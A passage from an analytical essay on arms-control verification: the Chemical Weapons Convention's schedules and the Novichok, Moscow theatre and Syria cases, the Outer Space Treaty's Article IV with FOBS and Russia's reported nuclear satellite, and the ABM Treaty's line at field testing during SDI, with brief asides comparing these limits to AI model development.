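When the convention opened for signature in January 1993, its schedules did not include a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had begun working on in secret in the 1970s, later known as *Novichok* ("newcomer"). Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, made it public in the early 1990s, while diplomats were finishing the convention. He said that one aim had been to hide production from future inspectors by using ordinary-looking ingredients. The Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and later dropped the case.

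Unlisted Novichok agents were still illegal as weapons, because Article II covers every toxic chemical. Its definition of a weapons production facility also includes plants for any unlisted chemical that has no peaceful use above one tonne a year but could serve as a weapon. However, the agents' absence from the lists changed what had to be reported. A laboratory could make a Novichok agent without coming under the 100 g, 10 kg or one-tonne limits, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it.

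Governments that knew about the agents had a reason not to list them, because a list entry has to identify the chemical and so shows others what to make. A leaked cable from 2009 shows that the United States instructed its diplomats to avoid discussing a book in which Mirzayanov had described the agents.

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed their result. Both Skripals survived. In nearby Amesbury that summer, Dawn Sturgess died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared.

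Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied any involvement and said it had never had a programme of that name. It proposed a joint investigation, which the OPCW's Executive Council voted down. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack, a conclusion the Russian government rejects. Russia sent the OPCW another note about the case in February 2026.

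The parties changed the schedules for the first time in November 2019, when they accepted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The new entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack and almost three decades after Mirzayanov's disclosures.

The amended schedules soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the same general type. The OPCW's laboratories identified the agent, which was not on the schedules. Russia denied responsibility and said its own doctors had found no poison. Navalny recovered but died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and Russian officials attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a frog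 toxin that is also not on the schedules.

Arias told the five governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under Article II, whatever the chemical's origin. The purpose test therefore worked as its drafters had intended, since nobody had to amend the convention before calling these poisonings a breach. But that reasoning applies only after someone has used the poison. The schedules are supposed to help inspectors find a programme earlier, but none of these agents was listed at the time.

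Better lists would probably not have prevented the attacks. The convention's quantity limits are meant to stop armies, and an assassin needs very little poison. People willing to break Article II in a secret laboratory have no reason to start declaring their product once it is added to Schedule 1. The amendment is more useful against a state that wants to appear compliant, which can no longer keep a declared research stock of these agents without explaining it to inspectors.

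### The law-enforcement exemption

Police forces use tear gas, and few governments would have joined a treaty that banned it. The convention therefore permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects wear off soon after exposure ends. States must declare which of these agents they hold, and Article I forbids using them as a method of warfare.

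The word "including" caused a problem because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. If so, the police might be allowed to use stronger chemicals, but the convention does not specify which ones.

On 23 October 2002 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Three days later Russian forces pumped an aerosol of a powerful sedative into the building, then stormed it and killed all the attackers. About 125 hostages also died, most from the effects of the chemical and the lack of prompt medical care.

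Russia's health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said that the substance was based on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors use as an anaesthetic. He maintained that it could not be called lethal in itself, that the hostages had died because captivity had weakened them, and that its use did not break the convention. In 2011, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's decision to use the gas had not violated the hostages' right to life, because the gunmen had explosives and the danger was real. But it found that Russia had violated that right in how it planned the rescue and provided medical help. The court applied human rights law and did not decide what the chemical convention allows.

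Russia had a serious argument under the Convention's text, because ending a siege is law enforcement and fentanyl was not on any schedule. The counterargument was that a chemical that killed about one hostage in seven is not of a type "consistent with" rescuing them. The larger worry was that a state allowed to develop a sedative aerosol for its police can study how to spread it, make it in bulk and train people to use it, which are the same preparations an army would need.

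On 1 December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to declare that using aerosols that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the convention's permitted purpose of law enforcement. Opponents, including Russia, China and Iran, wanted more legal and technical discussion first. Arias later explained the decision by saying that these chemicals do not meet the definition of riot control agents, because they can do serious and lasting harm.

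The decision closes the route that Russia took in 2002, but it applies only to use in aerosol form. Medical research on the same drugs continues because hospitals need anaesthetics. The convention's inspectors have little role in any of this. States do not have to accept regular inspections of their riot control agents, so the OPCW cannot verify that police stocks stay with the police. In 2014, the OPCW's scientific advisers reviewed 59 chemicals that states had declared as riot control agents and found that only 17 met the definition.

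The war in Ukraine has shown why that matters. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of using riot control agents in battle, and Russia denies the accusations against it. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams went there three times. Their laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected near the front line. Ukraine had asked the teams only to identify the chemical, so they did not report who used it. In July 2025, Russia also requested technical help, over what it described as Ukrainian plans to use chemical weapons. It was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026.

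### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria's case was simpler than the others because its government left much of its programme out of its declaration. In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* recounts that Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. Syria joined the convention that autumn, under threat of American air strikes and with Russian encouragement. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

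OPCW staff soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 onwards they recorded 26 outstanding issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration and insisted that it had given up everything. Investigators concluded that its forces were still using chemical weapons, often chlorine. The government denied this and said that its opponents had faked attacks or carried them out themselves. In 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote.

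Within a year, the inspectors had good reason to doubt Syria's declaration, but they could not prove what was missing while Assad was in power. They could compare documents, take samples at declared sites and ask questions. They could have gone elsewhere without Syria's agreement only if another state had requested a challenge inspection.

The OPCW began to get answers after Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities let it in, and former weapons experts agreed to talk. According to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026), more than 100 sites might have been involved besides the 26 that Syria had declared. By March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 locations, and Syrian officials had handed over more than 50,000 pages of records. Arias said the evidence confirmed that the old government had deliberately hidden important parts of the programme,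 but only seven of the 26 issues had been resolved.

Inspections can run into difficulty even when a government cooperates. In August 2025 former experts reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the OPCW, which might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, and both sides postponed the visit until the area was safe. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, where the team found parts that might have come from them. The authorities opened an investigation. The loss may have been accidental, but establishing what the cylinders were is now harder.

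Syria regained its vote in July 2026, when the parties cited a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to the Syrian state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

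The rest of the work depends on money that the OPCW may not have. Syria says it has neither the resources nor the expertise to do the job alone, and the OPCW's regular budget does not cover most of the cost. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A month later the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and might have to pause destruction in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that the organisation would freeze part of its work from 1 December (RIA Novosti, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026).

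## The Outer Space Treaty: a ban on placing weapons, not on building them

The Outer Space Treaty's main weapons clause depends on where a weapon is, so nobody has to judge a laboratory's purpose, as they must under the biological and chemical weapons bans. Russia or the United States can keep a nuclear warhead in a depot without breaking the treaty, but putting that warhead in orbit would break it, whatever the purpose.

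### What Article IV forbids

The two paragraphs of Article IV cover different places. In the first, states promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies, or "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner", according to the copy published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, fortifications and manoeuvres there, as well as tests of any type of weapon, including conventional ones. Military personnel may still go there for scientific research, which mattered in 1967 because many astronauts were serving officers.

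These stricter rules do not apply in orbit, where a state may station and test conventional weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, some analysts conclude from the treaty's repeated mentions of peaceful purposes that it could rule out all weapons in space. But in the 1970s the Soviet Union repeatedly tested satellites that approached a target in orbit and exploded beside it.

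Article IV also lacks the verbs "develop", "produce" and "stockpile", which caused much argument in the biological convention. The United States had already accepted that a state could possess such weapons on the ground. In the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union displayed what it called orbital rockets while a UN resolution against placing nuclear weapons in space was in force. A declassified paper from the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, records the US position that the display did not violate the resolution's express terms.

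| Activity | Under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear-armed satellite, or storing a finished one on the ground | Allowed |
| Sending a nuclear-armed ballistic missile through space | Allowed |
| Placing conventional weapons in orbit | Allowed |
| Flying an orbital bombing system without its nuclear warhead | Allowed |
| Flying a nuclear warhead for less than one full orbit | Disputed |
| Keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit | Forbidden |
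| Testing any weapon on the Moon | Forbidden |

Other agreements still apply. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, forbids nuclear explosions in space.

### How states can check

Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties. Visitors must give reasonable notice, and access is reciprocal. Nobody has yet built a base there. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, a history based on US archives, recounts that American negotiators wanted open access, as in Antarctica, while the Soviet side objected that unannounced visits could be unsafe. The Americans gave way because they thought any attempt to use safety as an excuse would be obvious.

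The treaty gives no right to inspect satellites in orbit or rockets before launch, although those are more likely places for a hidden bomb. Both superpowers had spy satellites to protect, and neither wanted such a right. The Soviet Union had agreed to the earlier UN resolution only on condition that nobody would inspect its payloads, and the United States told its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

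The United States therefore had to rely on tracking from the ground. In February 1967 American officials were highly confident that they could detect a satellite at launch, but they admitted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already warned that the United States could not verify whether an object in orbit carried a weapon of mass destruction. The administration accepted this because one bomb in orbit would not upset the balance between two countries with thousands of missiles. A useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large support system, which would be very hard to hide.

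Physicists have since proposed ways to look inside a satellite. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) considers a satellite about 2,000 km up, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. The protons would knock neutrons out of the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon on board. Danagoulian calculates that a small detector on an inspecting satellite could pick up these neutrons from 4 km away in about a week. American, Chinese and Russian satellites have passed each other at such distances without a serious crisis.

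Checking one suspicious satellite is much easier than finding a warhead hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, calculates what it would take to check the 7,852 Starlink satellites that were in steady operation in March 2026. Inspector spacecraft would fire a weak beam of high-energy photons at each satellite and look for neutrons from any nuclear material. A fleet of 69 inspectors could cover all the satellites in five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. Checking a random tenth would take 17 inspectors, but a state that had hidden five warheads would run only a 37 per cent risk of discovery. The scheme needs lasers that have not yet flown in space, and the satellites' owner would have to allow the close approaches. Both methods find a weapon only after it has reached orbit.

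### The Soviet fractional-orbit system

The first dispute over Article IV began less than a month after the treaty came into force. On 3 November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a *fractional orbital bombardment system*, or FOBS (McNamara, 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*).

An ordinary intercontinental missile follows a high arc that peaks about 800 miles up. A FOBS rocket instead puts its warhead into a low orbit, about 100 miles up. Before the warhead has completed one orbit, and only about three minutes before impact, a second rocket slows it down so that it falls on its target. The warhead can therefore stay below the view of some early-warning radars or approach from the south, where the United States had few. But it is smaller and less accurate than an ordinary missile's warhead,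 so McNamara thought the system would be useful mainly for a surprise attack on bomber bases.

The purpose of the tests was unclear. Since September 1966, American observers had followed Soviet flights in which an object came down just before completing one orbit. A memorandum sent on 17 October 1967 to Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the president's space council, listed four possible purposes and gave the most likely as practice for bringing spacecraft back from the Moon. McNamara thought a weapon more likely but said it was too early to be sure.

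He was more certain about the law. He told reporters that the Soviet Union had agreed not to place warheads in "full orbit", and that this was only a fractional orbit. Welsh objected the next day that Article IV does not contain the word "full". He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit once it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if somebody brings it down before it does.

Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, preferred the simpler argument that nobody had evidence the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and that the treaty did not prohibit developing or testing systems that could carry them. He also worried about McNamara's distinction because the Soviet rocket could clearly complete several orbits. If an unarmed one orbited twice, people might expect the United States to call it a violation, although it would not be one.

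In a cable to American embassies, the State Department made both arguments and added that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful as long as the warhead did not complete an orbit. Article IV was meant to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime, while a FOBS would stay on the ground until a war, as other missiles do. The department also said the treaty would not stop the United States from building its own FOBS.

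Keeny's argument fits the text and was enough to settle the case. The claim about full orbits was weaker, because Welsh was right about what an orbit is. It was also broader than the case required, because it would excuse even an armed flight. Policy probably had some influence. *Bombs in orbit?* suggests that the administration wanted Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more to it.

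The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1968, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*. Eliminating them required a rule that also covered development. In the 1979 SALT II treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, expressly including fractional orbital missiles. The treaty never entered into force, but the Soviet Union retired FOBS in 1983.

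In 2021, American officials said China had tested a similar system with a manoeuvring glider, while China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Under the 1967 precedent, the United States could not have called the test a breach even if its account was right.

### The Russian satellite

In February 2024 Mike Turner, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned publicly of a serious threat to national security. The White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. A spokesman, John Kirby, said that deploying the weapon would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which implied that Russia had not yet broken the treaty. By April the White House was openly describing a new satellite that would carry a nuclear device.

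One large nuclear explosion in space could damage many satellites at once. In 1962, before the test ban, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton device 400 km up in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Huber, the radiation it left behind damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or were launched in the following weeks. Almost 17,000 satellites and other payloads are now in orbit. Experts cited in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) estimate that an explosion would disable a third of those in low orbits within hours or days.

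In February 2022, Russia launched the satellite Kosmos-2553 into an unusual orbit with strong radiation. Russian officials said it was testing equipment under exposure to radiation and charged particles. The United States linked it to the weapons programme but did not say that it carried a bomb. If it was only testing components, it was as lawful as the unarmed Soviet flights of 1967.

President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. The United States and Japan then proposed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty, which Russia vetoed on 24 April 2024. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. American officials asked why Russia would veto the resolution if it meant to obey the treaty.

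The Security Council resolution that Russia vetoed would have done more than reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty. The draft also called on states not to *develop* nuclear weapons for use in orbit and to accept the need for verification, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2024). A state building such a weapon could have had a reason to block the draft even if it never meant to launch.

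Russia's ambassador gave a different reason for its veto, saying that the draft ignored other weapons in space, as Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*. Russia and China had proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suspected that they had hoped to force the United States either to veto its own resolution or to endorse a treaty it disliked. A Russian draft resolution failed by the same vote in May, according to UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council*. The United States objects that the treaty Russia and China want would be impossible to verify and would not cover ground-based weapons.

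The dispute became more urgent in late 2026. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated that Russia was developing the satellite. It warned that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). In early November Western intelligence services warned that Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027. On 23 November three German news organisations reported that the satellite, called Sputnik-S, had sat fully built near Moscow for several years.

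It is unclear how likely a launch is. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that the German reports say variously that Russia "could" launch, that the services "assume" it intends to and that it "apparently plans" to. He could not tell which word the analysts had used or how confident they were. Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, writes that the German government would not confirm the reports, though a spokesman said it took them very seriously. Russia's embassy in Berlin called them propaganda, and the Kremlin said they were hardly worth taking seriously. Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, reports that Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear weapons, did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

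### A clear breach that comes late

If the German reports are right, Russia has owned a finished orbital nuclear weapon for years without violating Article IV. It could also withdraw from the treaty with the required year's notice and then launch the weapon lawfully.

Once the satellite was in orbit, Russia could not legally defend it as research or as protection against someone else's weapon, because Article IV has no exception for either. Other states would see the launch almost at once, but it could be harder for them to prove what was on board. They might have to rely on secret intelligence, and Russia could say that the satellite was another radiation experiment.

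By then it might be too late to do much. According to the German reports, Sputnik-S would be operational soon after launch, and American intelligence believes there would be virtually no effective way to counter it. Before the launch, other governments can try persuasion and publicity. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told Cook that German warnings earlier in 2026 looked like an attempt to dissuade Russia through exposure. A limit on releasing AI models would also come late, because the finished model would already exist.

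This delay mattered less in 1967. The Johnson administration relied on the fact that orbital bombs would be dangerous only in large numbers, which would take time to launch and be easy to notice. Anti-satellite weapons can be dangerous in small numbers. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but this is weaker evidence of the treaty's effectiveness than it looks, because missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate, so governments had little reason to want orbital weapons.

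An earlier line would be hard to police, however. Russia lawfully owns thousands of nuclear warheads and builds many satellites, so a ban on developing Sputnik-S would require inspectors to find where the two were being combined. They would need access to satellite factories and launch sites, which both superpowers refused in the 1960s. Inspecting payloads just before launch would be a more modest step that left development alone but could catch a weapon on the ground.

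### Pledges not to destroy satellites in tests

Since 2022 a group of states has tried to restrict conventional anti-satellite weapons by giving up tests that destroy a satellite with a missile fired from below. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites this way: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. The Russian test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

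In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of *direct-ascent* missiles, which fly straight up to a satellite without first going into orbit. More than 30 other countries have made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained, so three of the four countries that had carried out such tests did not support the resolution.

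The pledge needs no inspectors, because radars in several countries can detect a satellite breaking apart and track the pieces for years. Countries also have little room to argue about purpose, since debris from a research project is as dangerous as debris from an attack.

But the pledge does not restrict the weapon itself. A state may still develop the missile, build it in quantity, deploy it and test it against an empty point in space. Russia had flown its interceptor several times before the 2021 test without destroying a satellite. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, and it can still test interceptors of that kind against dummy warheads. China has complained that the pledge does not limit the development, production or use of these weapons, and that the United States gave up tests it no longer needed. Both points are reasonable,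 but neither explains why China should keep the right to create more debris. The pledge is also only political, so a later American government could withdraw it without notice.

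## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a line at the first field test

The ABM Treaty came closer than the other three treaties to defining where research ends. The United States and the Soviet Union could do any laboratory work on sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based missile defences, but neither could field-test a prototype. The Americans put the line there because that was roughly where each side could begin to follow the other's work by satellite and radar.

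Both governments wanted to avoid a race between missiles and defences. If one built a nationwide defence, the other would need more missiles to get through it. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, quotes Henry Kissinger telling Congress that a limit on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

### What each side could build and test

The treaty let each side defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each (State Department, 1972). A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States soon dismantled its site in North Dakota because the limited protection wasn't worth the running cost.

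Article V forbade each side "to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, leaving only fixed, land-based ones. Article IV let both sides keep developing and testing those at agreed ranges, with no more than 15 test launchers each. The American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan.

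| Stage | Fixed land-based, 1972 technology | Fixed land-based, new technology | Sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field testing | Allowed at agreed ranges | Allowed at agreed ranges | Forbidden |
| Deployment | Up to 100 interceptors in each permitted area | Forbidden unless both sides agreed on limits and amended the treaty | Forbidden |

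The drafters stopped mobile systems at an earlier stage than fixed ones because a state could expand them quickly. Interceptors in orbit pass over the whole country, while a fixed interceptor near Moscow protects only that city. Interceptors on trucks and ships need little site preparation, so a state with a tested design could deploy many before its rival could respond, and the rival would have trouble counting them.

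### Where "develop" begins

Article V does not define "develop". Senator Henry Jackson asked what the word meant at the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearings in the summer of 1972. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, answered that the ban began "where field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working version that engineers assemble to see whether the parts function together. Laboratory development and testing, which came before field testing, remained lawful.

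Smith said verification was an important reason, since satellites and radars could not easily have detected the earlier work. He added that the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way. The two governments never made this a formal agreed statement, however. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited other testimony suggesting that permitted development might continue until deployment. Smith's answer deserves more weight because he was explaining this particular word.

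There is a good argument for drawing the line at field testing, where monitoring begins. Neither government could have shown that the other was breaking a ban on laboratory work, so the ban would have restrained only an honest one. Field tests are hard to skip, since few generals would rely on an interceptor that had never hit anything in flight. They are also much harder to hide than laboratory work, and both sides already watched each other's test ranges closely. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a finished model without leaving its own data centre.

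The Americans also tried to define a test's purpose by what an observer could see. Article VI forbade testing other equipment, such as anti-aircraft missiles, "in an ABM mode". *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) includes an American list of signs that a state had done so. One was a missile fired at a target that flew like a strategic missile. Another was a missile that climbed higher than necessary to hit an aircraft. A radar operator could check for both without knowing what the engineers intended.

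The weak point was the word "component", which covered interceptors, launchers, radars and anything able to replace them, but not every part inside them. Engineers might therefore be able to fly an infrared seeker on a research rocket if they could argue that a seeker without an interceptor was not yet a component.

### How the Strategic Defense Initiative pressed on the line

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit, most of which would eventually need the kind of test that Article V banned.

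The Pentagon divided its lawful work into laboratory research, field tests of devices that it did not consider components, and tests of fixed land-based systems at the agreed ranges. Most of the disputes were about the second category. The Pentagon called some of these devices *adjuncts*, meaning that they could help a component but not replace it. The State Department's letter had allowed adjuncts in 1972.

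The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope for tracking warheads. Officials first described it as finding targets at long range, tracking them and passing them to a radar on the ground, which was essentially the job of a large radar in the dismantled American system. After people questioned whether this was legal, the SDI office told Congress in 1988 that the aircraft could not perform a radar's basic functions. The next year, the office said an upgrade would add one of the missing functions.

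Zenith Star was a plan to put a powerful laser in orbit and fire it at rockets, but the laser was never launched. It would have been bright enough to destroy an ordinary missile hundreds of kilometres away. A 1988 Pentagon memorandum argued that the laser was not a substitute for an interceptor, partly because it turned slowly and its batteries lasted half an hour and took a day to recharge. It also said the test would not be in an ABM mode because the target rockets would accelerate downwards, while real missiles go up.

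Other experiments used reduced performance or a different flight path. In the Delta 180 test of September 1986, one satellite rammed another that was firing its engine like a rising missile. The interceptor could find its target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector. *Brilliant pebbles* were small interceptors meant for orbit. The SDI office planned to launch prototypes from Kwajalein and let them fall back, so that they would never be "space-based". The office also left out the main rocket motor, because the Pentagon accepted that a full prototype would break the treaty even on such a flight.

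The lofted tests had a fair legal basis, since the United States had taken "space-based" to mean in orbit long before SDI began. But a Soviet observer could not have checked a battery's life or a laser's turning speed from the ground. Such arguments were consistent with the treaty's wording but not with its purpose, which was to forbid what the other side could see. Smith said in 1985 that the administration's report on SDI's compliance read like the work of expert tax lawyers. Brent Scowcroft, later the first President Bush's national security adviser, suggested asking whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union conduct the same test.

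Useful experiments could pass that test. In February 1988, the Delta 181 experiment released 14 objects in space, including model warheads and decoys, and recorded them with several kinds of sensor. It raised no serious legal question because it did not intercept anything or carry anything that could have served as a missile defence.

### The broad and narrow readings

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. Under this interpretation, which became known as the *broad* reading, Article V's ban on development and testing applied only to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, so the United States could test a laser weapon in orbit but not deploy it. Until then, both governments had followed the *narrow* reading, under which Article V covered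 every technology.

The announcement surprised George Shultz, the secretary of state, and alarmed Congress and the NATO allies. Smith said the new reading would make the treaty "a dead letter". Within days the administration compromised by calling the broad reading legally correct but promising to keep to the narrow one for the time being. No SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s. Irish suggests that the Defense Department raised the matter so early to stop Reagan from agreeing at that November's summit to confine SDI to research.

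Both sides relied on two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, the parties agreed to discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles".

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated the list in Article II as part of the definition of an "ABM system". On that reading, a laser was not an ABM system, and Article V did not apply to it. He argued that Statement D would have been redundant if the articles already covered new technology. He also pointed out that in late 1971 Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on undefined future systems. If they had never accepted such limits, the United States was observing a restriction that did not bind the Soviet Union.

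Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, reviews the evidence and finds the narrow reading stronger on nearly every point. The word "currently" makes sense only if the list could change. Statement D refers to "ABM systems" based on other principles, so the term must include them. The statement also had its own purpose, because it made the rules for deploying new kinds of *fixed* systems clearer.

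The negotiating record supports the same reading. In August 1971 the White House told its delegation to seek a ban on testing futuristic mobile systems but not fixed ones. The American draft of Article V therefore mentioned "other devices" that could do the work of interceptors, launchers or radars. The Soviet delegation offered a text without the phrase. On 15 September its negotiator Victor Karpov said the phrase was unnecessary and agreed that his text meant "any type of present or future components". The Americans then dropped the phrase. Harbour thinks the later Soviet resistance concerned fixed lasers, which the two sides were still discussing, and reflected a fear of limits on Soviet air defences.

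Both governments had also treated the narrow reading as correct. The Reagan administration's own arms control report for the 1984 fiscal year applied the ban on space-based testing to directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. In April 1983 a senior Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, said that Article V covered lasers and microwave weapons.

John Rhinelander, the American delegation's former legal adviser, argued that the broad reading made no sense as a bargain. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at building existing equipment in quantity, while the United States led in new technology. Sofaer's reading implied that the Soviets had given up testing the mobile systems they could build but left the Americans free to test any they might invent.

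However, Sofaer had found a real flaw in the drafting. Irish, who also preferred the narrow reading on balance, observed that the negotiators could easily have written that the definition covered both current and new technologies. Instead, they gave up an explicit phrase in return for an oral assurance. The record of that assurance was still classified when the dispute began, so most of the public had to argue from the text alone.

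The broad reading would also have helped SDI less than its supporters hoped. The SDI office wanted to deploy interceptor missiles first, but that technology already existed in 1972, and both camps generally agreed that Article V banned testing it in space.

### How Congress settled it

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the classified record and published a detailed rebuttal in 1987. He was defending the Senate's powers as well as the treaty, because senators' consent would be worth little if a president could tell them a treaty meant one thing and later adopt another meaning. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reached a similar conclusion in a 106-page report, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*.

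Supporters of the broad reading replied that national security was at stake. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a May 1987 paper by Senate minority staff, argued that the treaty had stopped neither a Soviet nationwide defence nor a Soviet lead in advanced weapons, and should not hold back SDI. The claim about a nationwide defence was considerably exaggerated, since the SDI office itself estimated in 1988 that a large Soviet defence was more than a decade away.

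In 1987, with the legal dispute unresolved, Congress limited SDI's money to tests that the Pentagon had described as complying with the narrow reading. Harbour notes that, under a compromise, the restriction did not explicitly mention the treaty, so the administration did not have to give up its legal position. When the Senate approved a separate treaty on medium-range missiles in May 1988, it added a condition that no president could adopt a new interpretation of that treaty without the Senate's consent. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty soon after taking office.

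The funding limit worked because SDI needed large sums every year and Congress could see what it was paying for. However, the Pentagon still decided which of its own tests complied. The Soviet Union had no comparable limit, because its legislature at the time did not withhold money from the army.

### Reykjavik and the word "laboratory"

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik, in Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. They nearly agreed to halve their long-range nuclear forces in five years and to eliminate all ballistic missiles, or perhaps all strategic weapons, in the following five. At one point they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons.

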